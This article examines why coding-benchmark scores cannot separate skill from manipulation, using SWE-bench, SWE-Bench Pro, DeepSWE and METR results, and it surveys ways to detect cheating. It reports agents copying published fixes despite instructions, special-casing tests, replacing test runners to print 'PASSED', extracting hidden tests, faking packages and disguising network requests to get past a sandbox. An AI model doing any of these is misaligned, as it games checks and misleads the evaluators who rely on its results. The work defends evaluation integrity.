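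A model that stops retrieving answers can no longer pass some of the problems. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 problems on which Fable 5 had a violation, and it failed the other 12. At most four of the 24 passes involved a violation by Fable 5.1 itself. The two are different models, but this again suggests that the models could solve a majority, though far from all, of the problems for which they retrieved fixes.

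### Engineers look things up too

A developer could object that none of this is cheating, since professional programmers search the web constantly and a tool that didn't would be worse at the job. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program for path tracing, a method of rendering images. It found a small path tracer on a programmer's website and used it as inspiration without copying it. They argue that relating a new problem to solved ones is an important engineering skill, and that blocking the web would make the test less like real work.

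Whether retrieval counts against a score depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure writing a fix unaided or resolving issues with an engineer's usual tools. Jain asks evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure before they design the harness.

Poolside added a sentence to its prompts forbidding agents to use online solutions or copy from the Git history. In early tests, this reduced retrieval but didn't eliminate it. An agent that copies the fix despite this instruction has done something wrong, even if searching is normally acceptable, because employers expect agents to follow their rules.

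Widening the construct to include web searches only partly justifies the score, because every problem in SWE-bench has a published fix and most bugs that a company wants an agent to work on do not. If a company runs an old version of a library and needs a fix that the maintainers have already released, copying that fix is better than writing a new patch, and Opus 4.8's 87.1% may be the relevant figure. For a bug that nobody has fixed yet, the 73.0% it scored in the sealed environment is a better guide, though that score may still include some answers that the model remembered.

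## Why can the score alone not tell skill from manipulation?

Nothing in Opus 4.8's original score of 87.1% showed that it would drop by 14 points once the model couldn't look up the answers. Jain found that out by reading the trajectories and running the benchmark again. A coding score can't contain this information, for a reason that takes three premises and a conclusion to set out:

1. A score records only whether a system's code behaved correctly in the scenarios that the tests cover.
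2. Code written with skill behaves correctly in those scenarios. So does code from successful manipulation of the problem set, whether the system special-cased the tests, remembered the fix or looked it up.
3. Skill and manipulation lead to different results only in scenarios or on problems that the benchmark leaves out.
4. So a high score doesn't favour skill over manipulation.

One SWE-Bench Pro problem asked for a cache, which stores data so that a program can reuse it, in the Flipt project. Dan and colleagues found that the tests checked only how the code handles errors. A patch could pass even if its function for saving data did nothing and its function for reading data always returned "false". That patch would add as much to a score as one with a working cache.

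A score alone may not show skill even when a system did the work properly. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper about using agents to rebuild old software, describes a task that called for a program to simulate fluid flow. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, with 477 to 1,560 lines of solver code, and none of them hard-coded the expected answer, but someone had to read the code to find this out. A system could have passed without a real simulation, so the paper doesn't count the scores as evidence that the models can write one.

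### What a pass does to the odds

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because skilled systems make mistakes and attempts at manipulation can fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows how much this matters. For a program that is either sound or special-cased, it says:

odds of sound after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if sound ÷ chance of the result if special-cased)

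Suppose 100 programs have passed a benchmark's tests, of which 90 are sound and 10 are special-cased to the tests. A program picked at random from the 100 has a 90% chance of being sound. If we run the same tests again, all 100 programs pass again, so the chance stays at 90% however often we repeat the tests.

Now suppose we test a new scenario, like the year 2028 for the leap-year table, and special-cased programs pass it one time in five. A sound program is five times as likely to pass, so a pass raises the odds that the program is sound to 45 to 1, or 97.8%. Passing a second such test would raise the odds to 225 to 1, but only if special-cased programs that pass the first test are no more likely than others to pass the second.

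The 90% in this example has to come from somewhere other than the score. Someone who thinks only half the passing programs are sound will still think so after the same tests are run again. The new scenario would raise that person's estimate from 50% to 83%, much closer to the 97.8% reached by someone who started at 90%. Reasonable people could disagree this much, since the two audits of DeepSWE put the share of wrong passes at 0.9% and 43.5%.

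A new scenario still can't expose copied fixes. Suppose 30 of the 90 sound programs are copies:

| How the program was able to pass | Passed the original tests | Pass the same tests again | Pass a new scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system wrote a correct fix | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The system copied a correct fix | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The system special-cased the tests | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Share that are correct | 90% | 90% | 97.8% |
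| Share that are the system's own correct work | 60% | 60% | 65.2% |

We would now be nearly certain that the program works, but not much surer that the system could have written it. To test that, we need a new problem with no published answer. If systems that wrote their own fix solve the new problem 80% of the time and systems that copied one solve it 40% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system wrote its own fix from 65% to about 79%. One more problem is only moderate evidence because systems that copy often have some skill too. Evidence of skill therefore requires testing more scenarios within each problem and using more problems.

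A pass can even be evidence of manipulation when the tests require a detail that the instructions leave out, as with pylint. One such SWE-Bench Pro problem comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The instructions were to use the name of an application's folder when there was no better name. Two of the agent setups that Dan and colleagues tested followed them and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample" because the reference patch removes ".app".

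Dan and colleagues classed this kind of fault as the main one in 141 of the 731 problems (19%). They repaired 119 of these problems, usually by adding the missing detail to the instructions, and discarded the other 22.

### Don't hidden tests prevent this?

Hiding the tests makes special-casing much harder, as Zhong and colleagues found with their impossible problems. A benchmark developer could argue that a system can't fit its code to tests it never sees.

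Hiding tests doesn't make them cover more scenarios. An agent working on the Flipt cache couldn't see the tests, but a cache that stores nothing would still have passed them. Hiding tests also doesn't stop a system from remembering a published fix.

A system may also find a way to learn about the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw this when it ran its suite of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

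Even when the tests stay hidden, a developer can learn from the results whether each answer passed. A developer who tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score is using the hidden tests to choose it. That version may be more skilled than the others, or its mistakes may happen to be ones the tests don't catch.

### Isn't it harder to fake hundreds of fixes than to write them?

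A system could manipulate its way through 600 different problems with one method that works on all of them, such as searching for the published fix. Special-casing on that scale is unlikely, because each problem needs its own trick, and inventing 600 tricks would take more ingenuity than fixing the bugs.

Dan and colleagues caught a frontier model copying from GitHub on nearly half of SWE-Bench Pro's public problems. They also report a result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separately repaired version of the benchmark. When its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes.

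Some methods don't require finding a fix. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran its tests in the same sandbox the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple script could replace the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", and so pass without changing any of the project's source code. The script doesn't depend on the bug, so it could be reused on a hundred problems with no further ingenuity. The V2 harness prevents this by applying each patch to a fresh copy of the codebase and running the tests there.

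The objection is partly right. The model that copied from GitHub could solve about two-thirds of those problems without GitHub, so its high score reflected a lot of skill, but you couldn't tell how much from the score. A system that solves 60% of the problems by itself can copy enough answers to get the same score as one that solves 95% by itself.

### Can't we correct for known errors?

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If they know how often the test gives false positives and false negatives, they can correct the estimate, usually with a method called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI evaluation.

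The formula is easy to derive. Let *t* be the share of patches that are really correct, *a* the chance that the tests pass a wrong patch (false acceptance) and *r* the chance that they fail a correct one (false rejection). The observed score *p* combines the correct patches that pass and the wrong patches that pass:

*p* = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

Solving for *t* gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance) / (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

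Datacurve has published error rates for SWE-Bench Pro that we could use in this formula. It picked 30 problems at random, ran 10 model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. With those rates, an observed score of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.24 − 0.085), or about 76%, so the benchmark would underrate the system.

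If the system manipulates the problem set so that 40% of its wrong patches pass, the same observed score corrects to (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.24 − 0.40), or about 56%, so the observed score would overstate its skill. We can't choose between 76% and 56% without knowing how often this particular system's wrong patches pass, and the score doesn't include that information.

A false acceptance rate of 40% is plausible, even without deliberate manipulation. When Yu and colleagues ran their strengthened tests on SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent's score fell by 16.6 percentage points and the second agent's by 12.0. If the new tests are always right and the original ones never rejected a correct patch, the original tests accepted 44% of the leading agent's wrong patches and 35% of the second agent's. Both figures are probably somewhat high, since some of the new tests may be too strict. But the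 gap between them suggests that the same error rate doesn't apply to every system.

#### What Datacurve's figures measure

Datacurve's figures also can't be the error rates that the formula needs. VentureBeat reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. If the tests had misjudged 8.5% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct ones, their overall error rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%. But the two figures add up to 32.5%, or about a third, so they must be shares of all attempts. That means 8.5% of attempts were wrong patches that passed, and 24% were correct patches that failed.

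Shares of all verdicts need a simpler correction: subtract the wrong passes from the score and add the wrong failures. This is how prediction-powered inference, the other main method that Chen and colleagues examine, works in this case. They prove that it gives less variable estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. The two methods happen to agree on a score of 60%, but not on others:

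| Observed score | Corrected score if the figures were error rates | Corrected score if they are shares of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.9% | 45.5% |
| 60% | 76.3% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 105.9% | 95.5% |

Readers can tell that something has gone wrong with the 105.9% because it is impossible, but nothing about the 31.9% looks suspicious. The last column can't reliably correct any one system's score, because Datacurve's figures combine ten model configurations. A system that scores 30% presumably has fewer correct patches for the tests to reject than one that scores 80%.

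#### How well does anyone know the errors?

Reported error rates also depend on who audits the tests. Datacurve reported that the tests in its DeepSWE benchmark wrongly accepted only 0.3% of attempts and wrongly rejected 1.1%. Yao and colleagues' audit lowered the average DeepSWE score by about 20 points, which would mean that the tests had wrongly accepted about 20% of attempts. The two audits covered different runs, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Both relied on AI judges. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in showing that its tests are better than its competitor's.

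OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems are broken. Datacurve's overall figure of about a third counts wrong verdicts instead, so OpenAI's estimate does not confirm it. Neither figure applies to the current V2, for which Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 problems.

False acceptances are especially easy to undercount. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 faults found while building and checking its tests, of which 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one of the 28 cases, the researchers first blamed the model. The imbalance may mean only that the tests were too strict, but a surprising failure also gives people a reason to check the test, which a pass usually doesn't.

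Every correction assumes that error rates from the checked sample also hold for the unchecked results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to 65,704 pairs drawn from scientific peer reviews. The sample used to measure the AI judge's errors contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the paper describes applying the error rates to such pairs as a "plausible but untested assumption". This assumption is much less plausible when the error rates come from coding systems that don't manipulate their tests and are applied to one that does.

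A developer could avoid the assumption by accurately checking a random sample of each system's own patches, but small samples give very imprecise estimates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tried this for an automatic scorer of AI conversations, comparing two conditions with 48 checked cases each. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an uncertainty interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the corrected result couldn't show which condition was really higher.

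The coding formula has the same weakness. If the true false acceptance rate in the 40% example could be anywhere from 35% to 45%, the corrected score could be anywhere from 61% down to 48%. This uncertainty grows as the sum of the two error rates approaches 100%, because the formula divides by a smaller number. At 100%, correct and wrong patches are equally likely to pass, and no correction is possible.

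A score corrected by checking a sample of patches may be good evidence of how many patches are correct, but the checks supply evidence that the score alone doesn't. Unless the checkers also look for copying, the corrected score still doesn't show how many correct patches the system could have written itself.

### What happens when systems get many tries?

Grading errors inflate a score more when the system keeps trying until an answer passes. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing. A single attempt passes 6% of the time, while at least one of 50 attempts passes about 95% of the time (1 − 0.94^50). If the system stops at the first pass, only one in six accepted answers is correct.

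With one try per problem, the score would be 6% and the true success rate 1%. With 50 tries, the score would be about 95%, but the true success rate only about 16%. Extra attempts help the system find correct answers, but they also give it many more chances to pass the tests with a wrong one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with the short problems of HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted answers that passed the original tests, then used the much larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether those answers were right. They generated at least 200 answers per problem and model for HumanEval, and 50 for MBPP.

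Weaker models' accepted answers were wrong more often, but this could happen even if weaker models were no better at getting wrong answers past the tests. If the tests accept one wrong answer in four from every model, a model that gives wrong answers more often will also have a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted.

The result limits what retrying can achieve. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first try, and only 80% of a weak model's accepted answers are right, the weak model can't catch up, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o by retrying. Anyone who scored those models with only the original tests wouldn't see the limit, because every accepted answer counts as a success.

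They also found that the more attempts an accepted answer had taken, the more likely it was to be wrong, even though the model doesn't get worse from one attempt to the next. This happens because easy problems usually get an accepted answer within a try or two, so later attempts are mostly on hard problems, where the model gives more wrong answers.

Stroebl and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this, with numbers based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. It treats 58% of problems as easy and 42% as hard. The language model answers 87% of the easy ones correctly on any attempt but only 13% of the hard ones. The tests accept every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through these numbers gives the following results:

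| Attempt on which an answer first passes | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |

With one attempt per problem, the score would be 67% and the true success rate 56%. With unlimited attempts, the score would reach 100%, but the true success rate would never exceed 72%. The model would be the same in both cases, but the gap between its score and its true success rate would grow from 11 points to 28.

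Extra attempts may not be worthwhile if wrong answers are harmful. Stroebl and colleagues tested four models, assuming that a wrong answer that passes does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The best number of attempts was at most five for every model, even if attempts were free.

SWE-bench usually allows one attempt per problem, so this error doesn't affect its scores directly. But training and product development involve trying many things and keeping what passes, which is how AIDE's search selected a table of stored answers over a real compiler.

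Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a system's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who sees only that run can't tell that it was the best of ten. How often developers do this is unknown.

The score also depends on which problems are counted. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an audit that found flaws in more than a quarter of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Leaving those problems out raised the average score by 9.9%. There are good reasons to leave out broken problems, but a developer who decides which ones are broken after seeing the results could use the exclusions to raise its own score.

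### One model, three estimates

Even when an evaluator has read the trajectories and knows which passes involved cheating, measuring the model's skill is still difficult, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

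METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on what it does with the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
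|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Both assumptions were wrong for the model that copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, which could solve many, but not all, of those problems without copying.

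Leaving out the attempts assumes that the remaining ones are representative. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a horizon this high, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

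## Which checks can separate skill from manipulation?

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because nobody knows how the model would have done without cheating. Evaluators can often find out by changing something that affects manipulation but shouldn't affect skill. For example, cutting off the internet stops an agent from copying published fixes but should make little difference to one that writes its own. Each check works against only some kinds of manipulation.

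| Check | Special-casing | Contamination | Answer retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests on the same problem | Exposes it if a test covers a scenario the code gets wrong | No effect | No effect |
| Altered version of a known problem | Exposes code fitted to remembered tests | Exposes remembered answers that no longer work | Exposes copied answers that no longer work |
| Newly written problem | No effect | Rules it out until the problem enters training data | Rules it out until somebody publishes a solution |
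| Sealed environment | No effect | No effect | Prevents most of it |
| Reading trajectories | Often exposes it | Seldom exposes it | Usually exposes it |

### Running more tests on the same patch

The easiest check is to run held-out tests on patches that a system has already submitted. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, suggests tests that check different values from those the agent could see. A patch that looks up the tested answers in a table will fail such tests, but a patch with an honest mistake will fail them too, so somebody has to read the code to tell the two apart.

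Added tests can block a shortcut once somebody has found it. For each of the 23 weak problems in the sample from SWE-Bench Pro V2, Rajan produced a test that catches the wrong patch and accepts the reference patch. Such a test wasn't possible for 34 of the 324 wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data. A stronger search may find more shortcuts, as SWE-ABS did after UTBoost.

Comparing the text of a submitted patch with the reference patch can sometimes expose copying that extra tests can't. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that removes comments from submitted patches, makes other small adjustments and looks for systems with a high share of exact matches. A single match is weak evidence of copying, because a one-line bug may have only one natural fix. The script would miss a system that renamed a variable in each fix it copied.

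### Changing a known problem

If a model may have memorized the standard leap-year function, an evaluator can ask for the Julian calendar's rule instead, under which every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The memorized function gives the wrong answer for 1900, while a model that works from the instructions should do at least as well as on the original task, because the Julian rule is simpler.

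It's harder to alter a real codebase without making the problem more difficult. To use a drop in score as evidence of memorization, we first have to subtract the drop that the same alteration causes on problems the model can't have seen. For example, if a score falls from 80% to 68% on old problems and from 60% to 57% on new ones, the alteration itself seems to account for 3 points of the 12-point drop, leaving 9 that may come from memorization.

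When Chen and colleagues disguised Django and other projects in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, they used new problems as a control, so their results are fairly good evidence that familiarity had helped.

Evaluators can also alter a problem to catch cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) modifies the environments of 89 tasks from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench to detect when an agent opens a hidden solution or reads the tests. Some versions warn the agent to avoid such vulnerabilities, to test whether instructions are enough to prevent cheating.

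In every case flagged this way, the agent did access the answer. But the rates are a lower bound, because agents may use tricks that the traps don't cover. Also, an agent that opened the solution might have solved the task without it.

### Writing new problems

Datacurve released DeepSWE on May 26, 2026 as a contamination-free benchmark. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original problems for 91 active open-source projects, in five programming languages. Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects. Handwritten tests check how the finished code behaves and don't require a particular implementation, which should avoid faults like pylint's get_annotation. All agents use the same harness without internet access, and each configuration attempts the whole set four times.

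If the problems were original, no system released by then could have reproduced the fixes from its training data or looked them up. A system could still have learned a lot about the projects in training, and it could still pass with wrong code. Estimates of the share of DeepSWE passes with wrong code range from 0.9% to 43.5%.

An outsider found other problems within days. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, applied each reference patch and ran the tests it was supposed to pass, which took under an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four patches still failed.

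Kim couldn't say whether the four problems were broken, had tests that fail at random or depended on software that had since changed. Even if all four are impossible, a perfect programmer would still score 96.5%, so they can't distort the results much. It's more worrying that nobody seems to have run such a simple check before the release.

Kim also searched one project for signs that a DeepSWE problem wasn't original and found none, but one problem out of 113 is too few to support a claim about the whole set. Another criticism was that Datacurve had tested only ten problems, once each, before claiming that its simple harness matched or beat the AI developers' own harnesses.

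Datacurve revised the benchmark in June. Its announcement of version 1.1, DeepSWE (2026), reports that a search of the original projects found no code similar to the solutions as of June 5. Datacurve was checking its own benchmark, but if the search was thorough, it largely answers the question about originality. Datacurve also addressed two of Kim's three possible explanations by removing some unreliable tests and fixing problems with changing software.

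Version 1.1 grades each patch in a fresh container, a clean copy of the software environment, so an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the test program. Of the ten configurations that ran on both versions, eight changed by less than 4 points, and the average rose by about one point. If agents had often tampered with the old test program, scores should have fallen. But this is weak evidence that tampering was rare, because version 1.1 also repaired the tests, which could have raised scores.

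New problems can end up in training data once they are published. Kim could test the reference patches only because Datacurve had published them, and developers may now train models on them, deliberately or not. Keeping the problems private would delay this, but then no outsider could have found the four bad reference patches. Ganhotra similarly complains that outsiders can't check AI companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it.

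Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new problems. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns records of developers' work with coding agents into benchmark problems. Such problems rarely come with usable tests, so the method writes its own. It runs them on deliberately broken code to find tests that are too weak, and on the work of a "blind" solver, presumably to find tests that reject reasonable solutions.

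### Sealing the environment

A sealed environment keeps the agent away from published answers. In Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified runs, agents have no network access, and the Git history stops at the date of the bug report. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline too. It previously allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and learned only from other evaluators' published trajectories that they did not.

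SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Zheng, Shang and colleagues published in September 2026, is less strict. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks a list of websites that host code, hides traces of the tests and revises 102 problems that public reports and outside audits had identified. If the model that lost 186 passes and gained 15 attempted all 731 problems, blocking the leaks lowered its score by about 23 percentage points, compared with 14 for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's sealed rerun.

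Chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other between two runs, so it can't explain much of a 186-to-15 split. But the model may have used the blocked sites legitimately on some of the problems it lost. A list of blocked sites is also easy to get around, as Poolside found when its agents switched from GitHub to web archives.

Dan and colleagues instead let the agent's environment connect only to the AI model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, and the system blocked it. Agents that couldn't download a package sometimes made a fake one. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling did this, and Gemini did something similar on three problems.

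All of these attempts passed in the environment where the agent had worked and failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy. So sealing an environment can create new ways to pass, which the evaluator also has to block. Clean grading can't catch a fake library inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues look for those separately.

Not every agent with a fake package was necessarily trying to cheat. An engineer who needed the package would have downloaded it, and some agents may have been looking for a workaround. CAISI found that installing software was the most common use of the internet in its evaluations, so it still allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites in cybersecurity evaluations. A score from a fully sealed environment may therefore understate how useful an agent would be at work.

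### What the SWE-Bench Pro V2 audit changed

Sealing doesn't fix faulty instructions and tests, which is where Dan and colleagues spent most of their effort. They used AI audits to compare each problem's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and to examine why four agent setups had failed. The audits flagged 200 problems in the final round. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and rejected the flags on 45 problems, most often because the audit had wrongly reported a leak of the solution.

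The engineers required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and the hidden tests check, without describing how the patch works. They never changed a test to fit the instructions. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original problem or the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if that solution passed the tests. A final review of the whole set led to many more repairs.

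| Main fault | Problems repaired | Problems discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading setup or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

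More than half of the repairs fixed faults in the grading setup or the environment, such as running an entire project's tests when only a few mattered. So the total of 480 repaired or discarded problems doesn't mean that two-thirds of the benchmark had bad instructions.

Some repairs raised scores without the agents behaving any differently. The old grader couldn't run its tests if an agent had edited a test-data file that the tests also changed, even when the edit was correct. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way on the old version and none on the new one.

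Clearer instructions helped agents write patches that pass the tests. Dan and colleagues report results for 27 problems with repaired instructions. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of those problems, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

Discarding problems also raises scores. Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 remaining problems, or 99.4%. If it had failed all 89 discarded problems, it would have scored 87.3% on the original 731, so the discards added at most about 12 points. They probably added less, because Opus 5 could surely have passed some of the 33 discarded problems that had inadequate tests.

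We can't measure progress by comparing 99.4% with the earlier record of 80.3%, because the new version is easier in places where the old one was unfair and the models are newer. The repairs reduced one advantage of contamination, since a system no longer has to remember a required name or value that the instructions now state. But the published fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorized them.

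The audit also did much more to address false rejection than false acceptance. The engineers wrote no new tests for weak problems, though the final review added a check to one. In Rajan's sample of 100 problems, 23 had shortcuts. If that rate is typical, V2 contains about 150 problems with shortcuts.

### Reading trajectories

All the checks so far are based on results. Reading a trajectory can show how the agent got its result, which is closer to what Borsboom and colleagues wanted from validation.

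In late 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI used language models because there were too many logs for people to read. Three models read each trajectory along with its score, the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Each model rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People checked every case in which cheating had led to a pass.

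Five models attempted 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 passed two of them after reading a newer version of the code, and its o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests. In one of those five problems, the bug made an assertion fail. An assertion is a check that stops the program when something is wrong. The issue report suggested removing duplicate entries, but o4-mini disabled the check instead.

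CAISI found no successful cheating by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528 on this benchmark. NIST's published rates, 0.1% for looking up code and 0.2% for gaming the tests, are low partly because they average over all five models. For o4-mini alone, the rate was 1%, or five of 498 problems.

The rate was higher on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models must attack a server through a particular security flaw. In at least 4.8% of the logs, a model succeeded another way, such as by flooding the server with data until it crashed. On most of CAISI's benchmarks, failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restored them before scoring.

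Automated reviewers produce both false positives and false negatives. CAISI's reviewers often flagged legitimate solutions until CAISI gave them the intended solutions, and they struggled to tell from the trajectory whether an agent had succeeded. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases, so its figures don't establish how any particular model behaves. Traps like those in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* could help measure how many cases reviewers miss, because the evaluator would already know which agents had opened the answer.

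Evaluators with fewer logs can read them by hand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for its published capability evaluations and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected. It can't make a stronger claim because reviewers can't count the cases they missed. AISI also warns that more capable models may try harder to conceal what they do.

Trajectories are least useful for detecting contamination, because a model that has memorized a fix can write it directly. Reviewers might notice that an agent went straight to the right line without searching the code, but an agent familiar with the project might do the same.

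Evaluators who find a violation must still decide how to score the attempt. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. This choice can change the result greatly, as METR's estimates show. Repeating the attempt with the shortcut blocked is more informative than either option, because it shows whether the model could have succeeded without it.

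### Publishing the evidence

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if developers publish more than a total score. The SWE-bench leaderboard, for example, hosts the logs and trajectories behind its entries. When users discovered that agents could read fixes in the Git history, they could use these records to check how this had affected earlier results.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues compiled good practice into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether agents need the skill being tested to solve a problem, whether a pass means they solved it, and whether the developer reports the benchmark's limitations. Under the checklist, developers should, for example, isolate agents from the answers and provide an automatic solver to show that the problems are set up correctly. Kim did a check of this kind by running DeepSWE's reference patches.

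Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could solve without the skill being tested or couldn't solve even with it, seven had faulty grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, the tests were in a password-protected archive. An agent didn't need the password to replace them with a test that always passes, so it could score 100% without solving anything.

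A checklist can't show that a benchmark is valid, because one serious fault may matter more than twenty satisfied items. Its recommendations also vary in quality. One is to assess tests with measures such as code coverage, but when Yu and colleagues closed the coverage gaps in SWE-bench Verified's tests, they found wrong patches for only eight more problems.

Ganhotra wants the evidence to accompany every published score, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should report:

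- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the developer did about leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems

Ganhotra also applies this standard to audits. OpenAI announced that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public problems were broken but didn't publish its verdicts on individual problems. With those verdicts, anyone who had a system's result on every problem could have recalculated its score without the broken ones.

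Developers rarely publish those results either. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that they should do so by default. To show that this is feasible, it introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Total scores leave out a lot of information. In Dan and colleagues' comparison of three models in three harnesses, the choice of problem explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

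Results for individual problems can also point to passes that deserve investigation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* analyses 36,289 results from 68 systems with a Rasch model, a statistical model that gives each system an ability *θ* and each problem a difficulty *z*. Leaving out an adjustment for test conditions, the chance of a pass is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*))

The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. For a randomly chosen pass and fail, the model assigned the pass a higher probability 84.5% of the time. A single scale therefore predicts DeepSWE results fairly well, though that doesn't prove the scale measures skill. If a system fails easy problems but passes several very hard ones, its trajectories on the hard ones are a good place to look for retrieved answers.

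Publishing everything would help future models memorize the problems. CAISI suggests releasing data on a representative subset and keeping the rest private, or giving out solutions only on request. A developer could also publish which problems each system passed, identifying the problems by code number instead of including their text. Outsiders could then look for suspicious patterns but couldn't check whether the tests were fair.

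## Does a flawed score still rank models or predict real work?

Many people who look at a leaderboard only want to know which of two agents is better. A badly wrong score can still be useful to them if the error is about the same for every system, because a shared error doesn't change the ranking.

Grading errors also preserve the ranking if the false acceptance and false rejection rates are the same for every system and add up to less than 100%. A system that solves more problems will then score higher, even if every score is wrong. But the errors shrink the differences between scores. If the tests pass 40% of wrong patches and fail 24% of correct ones, a 10-point difference in skill becomes a 3.6-point difference in scores (10 × (1 − 0.40 − 0.24)), which chance could easily hide on a benchmark of 500 problems.

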